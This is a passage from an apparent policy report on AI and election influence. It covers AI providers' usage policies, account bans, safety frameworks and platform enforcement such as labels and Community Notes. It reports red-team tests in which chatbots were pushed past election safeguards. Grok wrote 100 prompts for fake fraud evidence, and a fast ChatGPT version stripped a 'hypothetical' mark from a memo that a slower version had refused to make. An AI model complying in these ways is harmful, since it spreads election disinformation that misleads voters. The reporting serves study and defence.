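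Investigating a crowd is still worthwhile, because it may turn out that nobody is directing it. No search can prove this, but a thorough one can make it likely. As a hypothetical example, suppose investigators initially think a wave of posts is as likely to have a sponsor as not, and they never wrongly identify one. If they can see payments and login data and would find a real sponsor 80% of the time, finding none reduces the probability that one exists from 50% to about 17%. If they have only public posts and would find a real sponsor 20% of the time, finding none reduces it only to 44%. A platform's statement that it found no evidence of coordination can therefore be much stronger evidence than the same statement from a researcher who has only public posts.

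Good evidence that content had no sponsor changes what a government can reasonably do. It has no grounds to expel a diplomat over the retired teacher's song about the finance minister, for example, and may have to consider that the song reflects public dislike of the minister.

### The cost of wrong attribution

In the illustration with a million accounts, the detector wrongly flags 9,980 people. The harm to them depends on what happens next. Review by a human does them no harm, a label on their posts may lead their friends to suspect that they are puppets, and a suspension in the last week of a campaign silences them when it matters most. They also have no good way to clear their names. Someone accused of taking money can show a bank statement, but that doesn't rule out cash, and no record can prove that someone never received instructions.

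People are probably most likely to be wrongly flagged as directed by a sponsor if they post often, stick to one subject and use AI to tidy their writing, perhaps because they are writing in a second language. Many of them will be ordinary activists, and their opponents and the governments they criticize have a motive to believe the flag.

Deceivers can also arrange a wrong attribution. Kramer deliberately chose the former party chair's number, which he found in campaign filings from the chair's political committee. Anyone who trusted the caller ID would have blamed someone working for the opposite result. The Slovak clip similarly put a confession in Tódová's voice. Corrections from her newspaper, the police and AFP came one to seven hours after Marček's post.

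Romania is the hardest case because voters bore the consequences. AUR has published a report of more than 400 pages whose title refers to the annulled votes of 9.4 million citizens (Rachieru (2026), in *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*). AUR is hardly neutral, because it was one of the two beneficiaries of the comment network that TikTok reported. But its complaint has some force even if that network was real, since a person who votes for a candidate after watching a paid influencer has still chosen them.

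How serious the possible error is depends on why the court annulled the election. If it did so on the grounds that Russia directed the campaign, the decision rests on an attribution that nobody has yet demonstrated in public. If it did so because a candidate hid his spending, as Dan maintains, the sponsor's identity matters much less, and the question becomes whether hidden spending justifies cancelling an election. Romanians have waited about a year and a half for Dan's report on the affair, which he was still promising in early December 2026.

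## Usage policies and account bans by AI providers

Each AI provider publishes a usage policy that lists what users may not do, and enforces it by refusing requests and closing accounts. A provider can act against a campaign without knowing who is behind it. For example, OpenAI could close the accounts that posed as Americans angry about electricity prices because of what they had asked ChatGPT to write, regardless of who was paying.

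### What users may not do

OpenAI appears to ban almost all political uses of its products. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on November 20, prohibit "political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, or demobilization activities" (demobilization means discouraging people from voting). A copy from November 2025 has the same clause on campaigning and lobbying, so the latest revision, which mostly concerned training rival models, protecting children and high-stakes uses, did not change it.

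As of September 2026, OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines the campaigning it prohibits as generating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign may use ChatGPT to summarize polls, plan events, brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will deliver. It may not use ChatGPT to write emails to voters, decide which voter should get which message or run a public chatbot, even if a person reviews each message. OpenAI says it restricts these uses because the public and governments need more time to adapt to AI.

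In *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), Anthropic prohibited campaigning and lobbying with its model Claude. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) replaced these blanket limits with bans on deception and voter targeting, effective September 15, 2025. As of late November 2026, the section on democratic processes in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* no longer mentions voter targeting. It forbids false information about candidates and voting, messages to voters at scale that hide their artificial origin, and content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or news outlet. Elsewhere, the policy bans fake personas, hidden sponsors, and building or selling tools for astroturfing. Its rule on impersonation exempts clearly disclosed parody and satire.

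OpenAI therefore mainly restricts scale, while Anthropic mainly restricts deception. The table applies both policies to some typical cases. These are interpretations of the rules, not decisions by either company.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A student's cartoon of a minister | Probably allowed | Allowed if it is clearly satire |
| One sincere post for a candidate | Unclear; one post is hardly "scaled", but posts are on the list of banned examples | Allowed if accurate |
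| A script for a phone bank | Allowed, since a person delivers it | Allowed if accurate |
| A party's openly labeled chatbot | Forbidden | Allowed if accurate |
| Personalized emails from a named campaign | Forbidden | Allowed if accurate and open about using AI |
| Drafts that supporters post while hiding the campaign's role | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| One man running forty invented voters | Forbidden | Forbidden |

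The companies agree about covert operations and mostly agree about jokes, but OpenAI restricts parties that campaign openly more than Anthropic does. OpenAI's restrictions also apply to everyone, not just official campaigns, so a supporter who sets up a bot to post for a candidate breaks the same rule as a party that does so.

Google's December 2024 prohibited-use policy for generative AI resembles Anthropic's. It forbids impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes when they are intended to deceive, and it allows exceptions for uses such as artistic work. It has no general ban on campaigning. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 4, an open-weight model released in April 2025, forbids disinformation, impersonation and fake online engagement, but Meta has little ability to enforce those terms on people who run the model themselves.

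xAI publishes the system prompts, or standing instructions, that its chatbot Grok receives before any user request. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that as far as the researchers could tell, the prompts' list of disallowed activities included things like helping to build a nuclear bomb but not election disinformation. System prompts affect what a model refuses, but they are separate from the contract users accept, so this omission doesn't prove that the contract has the same gap.

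OpenAI and Anthropic can also make exceptions for governments. OpenAI may approve otherwise prohibited uses case by case, and gives national security and law enforcement as examples. Anthropic may sign contracts that adjust its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Neither company mentions political persuasion as a reason for an exception. Oversight of these decisions still matters because governments run many influence operations, and the policies leave that oversight to the companies.

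### From refusal to ban

Enforcement usually starts when the model declines a request or a separate filter blocks the answer. Anthropic states that hitting one of its real-time blocks does not by itself mean that a user has broken the rules.

The next step is to examine the account's activity over time. One request for a comment about electricity prices is unremarkable, but two hundred requests, all written in Chinese, for comments in the voices of different Americans are a pattern. Both companies monitor use for violations. An investigator can then read the flagged conversations, look for related accounts and search social networks for the model's output.

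If the investigator finds a violation, the provider can choose from several penalties. Anthropic lists warnings, slower or limited access, suspension and termination. OpenAI users can appeal. Closing one account achieves little if its owner can open another, so Anthropic prohibits using another account to evade a ban and coordinating several accounts to avoid detection.

Finally, the provider can warn others. OpenAI's threat reports describe sharing indicators, such as web addresses and account names, with other companies. A platform can use an account name to find the posts, and another AI provider can check whether the same people are among its own customers. This cooperation is largely voluntary. AI companies made joint promises about elections at the Munich Security Conference in 2024, but Norden told Hendrix that the agreement's website seemed to have disappeared and that he knew of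 no recent reporting on how well the companies were keeping their promises. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies in March 2026 to recommend measures against deceptive election content.

The campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi shows that a provider can see how people use its model but not what they do elsewhere. After ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, OpenAI saw nothing more until the user returned with a status report, and it had to search public platforms for the videos and posts. If the user had written the report without ChatGPT, the refusal would have appeared to stop the campaign.

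### The Brennan Center's tests

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested how well the safeguards work in practice. Its researchers posed as people who believed false claims about US elections, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud, and put those claims to six chatbots. They took details for these personas from the biographies and social media feeds of real election deniers. All six chatbots disputed every conspiracy theory, even when the researchers kept pressing.

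The details were less reliable. A third of the responses contained a factual error, a third had a broken link or misleading citation, and half had at least one of these problems. Ahmed gives the example of Claude, which correctly rejected the idea that bribing one election worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Norden blamed many of the broken links on the Trump administration, which had taken down the government pages that the chatbots cited.

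ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) gives similar results for six models. No model affirmed misleading claims more than 4% of the time, although Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of them and Google's Gemini to 18%.

These tests mostly used familiar falsehoods, for which the models have plenty of debunking to draw on. Norden is fairly optimistic because new election rumors tend to repeat old themes. A new lie about a particular candidate is harder for the models to handle. On October 20, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, which describes the video as Russia-linked and probably AI-generated. Anthropic's policy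 forbids planting misleading sources for AI systems to find, but the people who made the video could have done so without Claude.

The chatbots did much worse when the Brennan Center asked them to help deceive. All of them gave advice on making election content as convincing as possible. The researchers then asked for 100 prompts that someone could paste into any image or video generator to produce fake evidence of fraud. Most refused because this would spread disinformation. Grok warned that some of the content could lead to civil unrest, noted that its rules did not prohibit election disinformation, and wrote all 100. In later runs it left out the remark about its rules but still wrote the prompts.

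Every tool the researchers tried produced deceptive media from at least some of the prompts. A slower version of ChatGPT refused to make a fake Homeland Security memo but offered one from the "Department of Hypothetical Security", marked as fictional. When the researchers gave this to ChatGPT's faster version, it removed the mark and restored the real department's name, producing the memo the slower version had refused to make.

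*The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris 2026) likewise concluded from tests of six models that users can easily bypass election safeguards. In October, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that a rerun of the spring tests on six image generators found real improvement at only one company, apparently OpenAI, since Ahmed writes that ChatGPT now consistently answered such prompts with cartoons. By contrast, Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

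Chatbots that mistook AI-generated pictures for real ones sometimes attributed them to real events and credited real photographers. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots didn't check for the labels that California now requires. Gemini was the exception in the tests Norden described, and it was also more careful to say that a missing label proved nothing.

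These results show what a determined person can get from the tools, but not how often people try. Influence operators are at least as determined as researchers. The retired teacher with a song about the finance minister would probably give up sooner, or might never ask for anything the tools refuse.

### Why repetition helps the provider

Bans work better against an operation than against a crowd because a persistent user gives the provider many chances to notice. Suppose, as an illustration, that a very poor filter flags 1% of political requests, whether or not they break a rule, and that each flag is independent of the others. The provider investigates any account with at least three flags. A user who makes n requests then faces an investigation with probability

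1 − [0.99ⁿ + n(0.01)(0.99ⁿ⁻¹) + (n(n − 1)/2)(0.01²)(0.99ⁿ⁻²)]

This is about 88% for an operator who makes 500 requests, about 0.1% for someone who makes 20, and zero for someone who makes one. The filter can't distinguish a propagandist from a satirist on any single request, but the count separates heavy users from light ones.

An enthusiast who asks for 500 lawful jokes about a senator would face the same 88% chance of an investigation, and a person would have to read the account's history to tell the enthusiast from the operator. The operator can also spread the 500 requests over 25 accounts, which cuts each account's chance of an investigation to 0.1% and the chance that the provider investigates any of them to about 2.5%. Anthropic's rule against coordinated accounts addresses this, but the provider first has to link the accounts through something they share, such as a payment card or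 a repeated prompt.

When a million people each make one picture, the provider has no such history to examine and can only decide whether to refuse each request. Many of the requests will be lawful, and closing an account after one bad request would punish a user who may never intend to make another. Even a picture that later deceives a million people may have come from an acceptable request, as the satirical image of Trump on a front porch did.

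### Open-weight models and switching

People banned by one AI provider can try another. In January 2024, OpenAI banned the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a super PAC supporting him. The PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, according to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

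A simple calculation shows how quickly choice weakens refusals. If each of six tools independently refuses 90% of requests for a certain kind of fake, the chance that all six refuse a particular request is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

so almost half of the requests get through somewhere. The real figure could be better or worse, because companies may refuse the same obvious requests and miss the same subtle ones. The Brennan Center's researchers also did something the calculation leaves out, which was to combine tools, using one to finish a picture that another had only partly refused to make. An industry-wide safeguard is therefore not much stronger than its most permissive member, and an open-weight model on a home computer may refuse nothing once somebody has removed its safeguards.

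After a ban, an organized operation can switch to another model in an afternoon, perhaps with some loss of quality. Several operations that OpenAI exposed used ChatGPT alongside other models, and the Chinese police-linked teams already ran mostly open-weight ones. Banned operations lose their working prompts and may have their methods exposed in a public report, but they have staff who can start again.

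Ordinary users react differently because they have little at stake. In the earlier numerical example of connective action, AI cut the effort of making a post to 0.1, and everyone whose reward for self-expression exceeded 0.09 took part. If a refusal sends people to a second tool and doubles the effort to 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.19 and the most casual contributors drop out. Refusals may therefore reduce amateur content more than an operation's output. This isn't clearly a success, because casual contributors are the least likely to have meant any harm.

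### Satire and lawful campaigning

The Brennan Center wants stricter refusals. Ahmed argues that election content deserves the extra caution that companies apply to other sensitive topics, and that refusing outright may sometimes be better than quietly changing one detail that users can reverse with another tool.

But a rule strict enough to stop the fake memo could also stop a lot of political humor. Columbia University's Tow Center tested six image and video tools on 15 public figures, and Columbia Journalism Review describes the result as a patchwork of restrictions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a bill against deceptive election content and later posted AI images of himself and his opponents that parody Donald Trump's social media style. A tool that blocked all pictures of politicians would stop these images and the student's poster along with the forgeries.

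OpenAI's cartoons are a better compromise than a refusal. A cartoon of a minister stuffing a ballot box can convey a joke or an accusation, but few people would mistake it for a photograph. The compromise fails if another tool can turn the cartoon into a realistic picture, and it doesn't help with text, which has no equivalent of a cartoon.

OpenAI's restrictions on campaigns are harder to justify as a way to prevent deception. A town council candidate who uses AI to help write an email to voters and signs it with their own name deceives nobody, and a rich opponent can pay staff to write the same email. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that challengers' campaigns produced more detectable AI content than incumbents' did, so a ban that everyone obeyed would probably affect challengers more.

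One reason to be more careful with campaign chatbots, even open ones, is that nobody can read every answer a chatbot will give, whereas a candidate can read an email before sending it. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that voters may receive false information or promises that the campaign doesn't endorse. This is a reason to hold campaigns responsible for their chatbots' promises, but a weaker reason to ban emails that a person has checked, as OpenAI does. On balance, Anthropic's approach, which lets open campaigns use AI and concentrates on deception, does less damage to ordinary politics. However, it allows a well-funded party to send an unlimited number of true messages, provided they don't count as spam.

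These usage policies bind users but don't stop a provider from persuading people itself, since the provider decides how its chatbot answers millions of political questions. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes efforts to measure and prevent political bias in Claude. Tests like the Brennan Center's and ISD's are an outside check on such efforts, though neither would detect a chatbot that slightly favored one party's accurate arguments.

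### Persuasion in safety frameworks

AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model and what they will do if a model has them. Usage policies govern what users do, while companies use these frameworks to decide whether a model is too capable to release with its current safeguards.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion. The April 2025 version of the framework removed the category, and OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. The revised framework concentrates on severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of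 billions of dollars in damage. The harm from a swung election is hard to measure in those terms.

The argument for dropping persuasion from OpenAI's pre-release testing is that campaigns usually struggle more to get attention than to find a persuasive enough model. The argument against is that the substitutes, usage policies and account bans, work only where OpenAI can monitor use. In August 2025 the company released open-weight models, and it can't ban anyone from running them. Developers can act on an open-weight model only before its release, so persuasion testing matters most for these models.

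Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings over the course of interactions, plausibly causing severe harm. Measuring whether a model meets it is difficult because, as Akbulut and colleagues found, counting a model's manipulative techniques does not show whether they work. A developer would have to test the model's effects on people.

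The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Its safety chapter names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. The chapter describes this manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. OpenAI therefore agreed to assess, under the code, a risk that it had removed from its own framework three months earlier.

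All of these documents mainly assume centralized persuasion. OpenAI's substitutes are a ban on scaled messaging and a team that looks for influence operations. DeepMind's threshold fits a single misuser, such as the man with the forty invented voters, whose chatbot talks to many people. The code's "strategic" distortion requires someone with a strategy. These measures would mostly miss a crowd, because a supporter who fakes a picture of a stained ballot needs an image generator that will draw ballots, not a persuasive model.

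Developers could test for that more directly. Before each release, they could reasonably run the 100 prompts that Grok wrote for the Brennan Center through their image generator, along with a matching set of obviously satirical prompts to make sure that it still produces satire. A test like this could have warned Meta that its tool had begun to allow the fake executive order.

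## Enforcement by social media platforms

Once a fake picture has left the image generator, the AI provider has little control over it. The platforms where people post it can still delete it, label it, attach a correction, recommend it to fewer people or stop the poster earning money from it. They can also close the accounts behind a campaign. The best-known rule for doing so is Meta's ban on coordinated inauthentic behavior, which covers Facebook and Instagram.

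### Judging conduct instead of content

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines inauthentic behavior as complex deception by a network of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups controlled by the same person or people, who aim to deceive Meta or its users or to evade its rules. The policy classifies this as coordinated inauthentic behavior when it is particularly sophisticated, "false identities are central to the operation", and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic.

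The policy applies regardless of content or ideology. One reason, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, is that Facebook considers content an unreliable signal, because deceptive campaigns reuse real posts to build an audience and real people unknowingly share memes that operators made. In a recent example from Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), a rule against false content would not have caught posts by a Russian network that promoted genuine Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative.

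Judging conduct should also make the rule harder to evade with AI. Every network Meta disclosed in the threat report used generative AI in some form, from profile photographs to automated video production. Meta says it found them through behavior, technical indicators and links between accounts, which AI can't fully disguise. But the report covers only the networks Meta caught, so it doesn't show how many Meta missed.

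### How the definition has changed

In 2018 Facebook's head of security described coordinated inauthentic behavior as groups of pages or people working together to "mislead others about who they are or what they're doing". By 2022 the definition covered "adversarial threat actors" who used fake accounts to influence public debate. Rogers and Righetti (2025) argue in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?* that this narrowing lets most coordinated activity stay on the platform.

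A search of Facebook for accounts that repeatedly shared the same links almost simultaneously found 19 highly coordinated networks. Some were influence operations, but most were media groups, political activists, gambling advertisers, scammers or people who had hijacked large public groups. One influence operation coordinated in nearly the same way as media groups sharing their own news stories. A platform that looks only at timing can't tell them apart, so it has to identify who is coordinating. Meta acts against hostile actors and leaves the others alone.

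The change log in Meta's policy shows that the definition has since become broader, because it no longer requires an attempt to manipulate public debate. It has also become narrower, because an earlier version also banned deceiving users about how popular something is or who owns or controls a page, while the current list mentions only the identity or origin of an audience or of the entity behind an account. False popularity is central to astroturfing, and two Dutch legislators hid their control of a Facebook page to pass it off as the work of supporters. Other Meta rules may still cover some of these deceptions.

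### Three cases

If an office of ten people runs accounts for 300 invented voters who attack a tax bill, and takes steps to avoid detection, this is coordinated inauthentic behavior. Meta would remove the accounts even if everything they said about the bill were true. In one case from Israel, Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Some were automated and used AI to write relevant comments under the network's main posts, a tactic the operators called "Mother-Child". A man running accounts for forty invented voters from a laptop could also break the rule, because the policy covers networks controlled by a single individual.

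If 5,000 volunteers post AI-written scripts against the same bill under their own names, they are engaging in cyborg propaganda. *Puppets or partners?* concludes that such campaigns fall outside Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior. The researcher Shannon McGregor, quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, calls enlisting supporters in coordinated social media efforts a routine campaign practice. The campaign would meet Meta's definition if the organizer told volunteers to open accounts under invented names, as the Moldovan curators did. Meta has also long acted against some deception that does not meet the definition, and Gleicher (2020), in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, acknowledged gray areas between acceptable and deceptive behavior.

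In the last case, strangers copy a cartoon of the finance minister and add their own jokes. No one controls them as a group, so there is no network to remove, however unfair the cartoon is. If an influence operation drew the original, Meta can remove the operation's accounts, but its policy allows uninvolved people and communities to stay, so their copies can keep spreading.

### What takedowns achieve

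Meta has disrupted hundreds of these networks since it began reporting on them, including 53 from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. Many are small. One network that promoted the Strong Armenia party before Armenia's June 2026 election had 25 Facebook accounts, 13 pages and 13 Instagram accounts. About 9,600 accounts followed the pages.

An operation loses its audience when a platform closes its accounts, but a well-funded sponsor can buy another. When Meta removed a network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, the network's pages had about 184,200 followers and it had spent about $21,400 on advertising. If the ads brought in all of those followers, each cost about 12 cents. The operators avoided Meta's rules on political advertising by running patriotic but non-political ads and then posting political content to the people who followed the pages.

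Operators that platforms remove also tend to return. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta first reported in 2022, stopped suddenly in late January 2026 and came back in March with ads aimed at Hungary before its election. Meta says it usually blocks the ads before anyone sees them. The organizations behind Doppelganger have also started smaller campaigns aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States. Meta concludes that disruption makes an adversary's work harder but rarely eliminates the threat. Although Meta is judging its own work, it has little reason to understate its success.

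### Labels on AI content

An AI label tells users that a post contains AI-generated or AI-altered material. Platforms can apply it without knowing who made the post or whether anyone directed it. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues audited labels on four platforms in August and September 2026 for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). As part of the audit, they made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them without disclosing that AI was used.

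| Platform | What creators must label | Test uploads the platform labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not images | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | AI-made or heavily edited content with realistic scenes or people | 10 of 17 |
| X | No explicit requirement | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | 5 of 8 |

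Together the platforms labeled 36 of 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried provenance marks that freely available tools could read. Platforms also stripped most of these marks, so if someone downloads a labeled video and reposts it elsewhere, the next platform may have much less to detect.

The results were worse for posts that were already circulating. The researchers collected 400 posts by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump" and judged 43 of them to be deepfakes. Only 14 of these, or 33%, had a platform label, so at least one in 13 unlabeled posts in this sample was a deepfake. Such searches probably turn up more deepfakes than an ordinary feed does, but deepfakes in the full sample, which included posts found through AI-related searches, had a median of 160,000 views.

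AI labels may have less effect than their supporters hope, even when people see them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a nationally representative sample of British adults.

 

In one experiment, participants who saw a label saying that AI had written a text about a policy rated the text as less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but the label had no statistically significant effect on their support for it. For a defender worried about persuasion, support matters more than perceived accuracy. The experiment tested text, so its results may not apply to labels on realistic video.

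Labels can also make people doubt true claims and trust misleading AI content that has no label, according to studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review. Labeled posts can get less engagement, which gives creators a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

A label saying "AI-generated" does not tell viewers which words a campaign has changed. Walker (2026), in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, describes an ad by Ken Paxton, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, in which a realistic AI version of his opponent James Talarico delivered Talarico's past remarks with some of the wording changed and some of the context missing. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at UC Irvine, told Walker that such an ad can leave viewers with negative feelings about a politician even if they know it is synthetic.

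*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) warns that wrong labels can harm honest users through demotion, removal or damage to their reputations, and calls for clear explanations and a real chance to appeal. YouTube already does some of this by letting creators remove labels that its internal detection system applied, but not labels based on stronger evidence such as a provenance mark.

### Deleting deepfakes

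Platforms delete deepfakes only in certain cases. Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, a page updated in June 2026, says the company removes misinformation that is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interference with political processes. X lists the kinds of synthetic media it prohibits.

Two to four weeks after collecting their sample, Rijsbosch and colleagues checked whether the 75 deepfakes in it were still online. Three were gone from TikTok and one from Instagram, and all those on X and YouTube remained. The creators may have deleted some of the four themselves. X had age-restricted four others, all of them sexual.

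Instagram's enforcement looks much stricter in its own figures. Between January 2025 and September 2026, about 9% of the moderation decisions it reported to an EU database concerned synthetic media, and it removed or demoted 99.97% of that content. But the database only includes posts that Instagram had decided to act on, so the 99.97% excludes deepfakes it missed or left alone.

Deletion makes most sense for a fake that can do its damage within hours, such as a false notice that a polling place has closed. This holds whether a ministry or a student made it. If thousands of people have already copied the fake, the platform also has to find the copies.

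### Crowd-written notes and fact-checks

On X, volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. This program, Community Notes, displays a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that X infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. In simplified form, the model predicts a rating as

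rating = m + g + h + (v × w)

where m is the average rating, g is how generous the rater is, v is the rater's viewpoint, w is the note's slant and h is the helpfulness that viewpoint doesn't explain. X displays notes with a high h.

Suppose that 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1, 10 have a viewpoint of −1, and m and g are zero. If all 90 approve a note and all 10 reject it, then h + w = 1 and h − w = 0, so h is 0.5. A note that 70% of each group approves has an h of 0.7. This is higher even though 90% of all raters approved the first note, so a party can't get the higher score simply by recruiting more raters.

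Community notes reduce the spread of a post but usually arrive late. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin et al., 2025) estimates that a note cut later reposts by 46.1% but reposts over the post's whole life by only 11.6%. The ratio of these figures suggests that only about a quarter of the expected reposts were still to come when the note appeared. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, whereas a post gets half its reposts in about 6.25 hours on average.

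Delays are longer in a crisis. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found that only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024 received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear.

Most proposed Community Notes on X never appear, and political notes are even less likely to. According to R Street Institute, X displayed 8.9% of notes written by people between September 2025 and March 2026, but only 5.7% of their notes on politics. Raters have to agree across political lines, which is hardest on the subjects that divide them. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on political posts were more likely to do so.

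AI may help write Community Notes. Since 2025, X has let AI accounts submit notes for human volunteers to rate. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 15.8% of those on politics. But AI and human notes both took about six hours to get a verdict because human raters remain the bottleneck, so AI can speed up the process mainly by spotting misleading posts sooner.

Community Notes are weak against crowds because each note belongs to a single post, while a crowd repeats a claim in many posts. X already reuses notes on posts with matching images or videos. Arora and colleagues tested whether notes could also be reused by matching text, comparing claims that had received notes on X with posts on Bluesky, a smaller network. Of 340 claims, 140 also appeared on Bluesky, and 47.8% of the matching posts were published after a helpful note already existed. Only 72.6% of the automated system's matches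 were correct, so more than a quarter of its notes would have been attached to the wrong posts, too many for it to run without human review.

Notes can also pressure people to delete their posts. The University of Rochester reports that users were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes than posts whose notes stayed private. A real person may be embarrassed in front of people they know, but an operator running 300 fake voter accounts has less to lose. Organized campaigns can also attack the notes themselves. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes research in which a small share of low-quality raters could keep helpful notes from appearing.

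Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace its US professional fact-checking program with community notes. In 2026, its Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that reviews the company's content decisions, considered whether Meta should extend the notes to other countries. According to Just Security, the board neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion but set out when Meta should hold back. The board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* lists repressive regimes, some elections, and crises and conflicts as situations where notes could do harm. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checkers, urged Meta to use notes alongside professional checks, which Meta had not yet ended outside the US. Using both seems better because professionals can check a divisive claim without waiting for opposing camps to agree, though some users will trust them less because they don't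 need that agreement.

### Recommendation and advertising income

A platform can also leave a post up but recommend it to fewer people. Demotion works best when a few accounts get most of the views. In the invented example where ten accounts had 80% of the views and a thousand small ones shared the rest, halving the reach of the ten would cut total views by 40%, compared with only 10% for halving the reach of the thousand. There is little public evidence on the effects of real demotions, because platforms publish some figures on how often they demote posts but seldom report what happens to opinion or sharing afterwards.

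*Puppets or partners?* proposes risk standards that penalize the amplification of synthetically coordinated content. Applying them requires identifying coordinated posts, but when few accounts are coordinated, most of a detector's flags can be wrong. Pausing recommendations of a flagged account while a person reviews it harms a wrongly flagged user less than suspending the account.

Losing advertising income affects a different group. Income from a post, m, adds to the left side of the earlier inequality for connective action:

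b × dp + e + m > c

Suppose b × dp is 0.01 and the effort of posting, c, is 0.1. Someone whose reward for self-expression, e, is 0.05 would not post without income, but would post if the income, m, were 0.2 and stop if it were taken away. The retired teacher, whose e is 0.5, would post either way. Cutting off income therefore discourages people who make political content for money and largely spares those who believe in what they post.

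Demonetization does little against people whose money comes from outside the platform. Sponsors paid the Moldovan recruits directly, and Meta reports that a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages used AI-made posts to find victims for gift-card fraud.

Account takedowns work much better against centralized operations, where one decision removes every account, than against a genuine crowd. Labels, notes and limits on reach or income can work against a crowd because they don't require finding an organizer, but for the same reason they also affect lawful speech.

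### Free expression and ranking

The retired teacher's song about the finance minister is lawful, but a platform can silence the teacher almost as effectively by recommending the song to nobody as by deleting it, and the teacher may never find out. A platform's owners could also use demotion to help politicians they like. People who object to these tools on free-expression grounds can accept the removal of fake accounts, since nobody has a right to pose as 300 voters, and still reject any penalty for a real person's opinion.

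The usual reply is that platforms already choose what people see. A feed can show only a few of the available posts, so a formula has to rank them, and no ranking is neutral. Rogers and Righetti add that the ways platforms measure success encourage people to coordinate. If a formula that rewards engagement ranks a party's posts above a teacher's song, changing the formula removes an advantage that the platform gave the party.

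This reply shows that nobody is entitled to a recommendation, but it doesn't justify every reason for withholding one. A limit on the reach any account gets from posting forty times a day applies to the minister's supporters and critics alike, whereas demoting songs about the minister does not. The posting limit extends Meta's principle of judging conduct to the ranking of posts. It could still affect one side more, since one party's supporters may post much more than the other's.

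Users and researchers also need to be able to check how platforms apply such rules, but the public record is incomplete. Meta moved from quarterly to half-yearly reporting in 2026 to match the timing of EU requirements, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). X doesn't disclose how it detects AI content. Rijsbosch and colleagues could not isolate labeling decisions for any of the four platforms in the EU database of moderation decisions, and only Instagram's entries allowed a meaningful breakdown of decisions on synthetic media. A researcher could not use these records to determine whether a platform was demoting one party's satire more than another's.

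## Election and transparency law

Platforms and AI providers can change their rules at will, as Meta did when it ended professional fact-checking in the US. Laws are harder to repeal, and they can bind people who never agreed to a company's terms. The laws relevant to AI persuasion differ most in whom they bind.

| Who is bound | Law | Main duty | Status |
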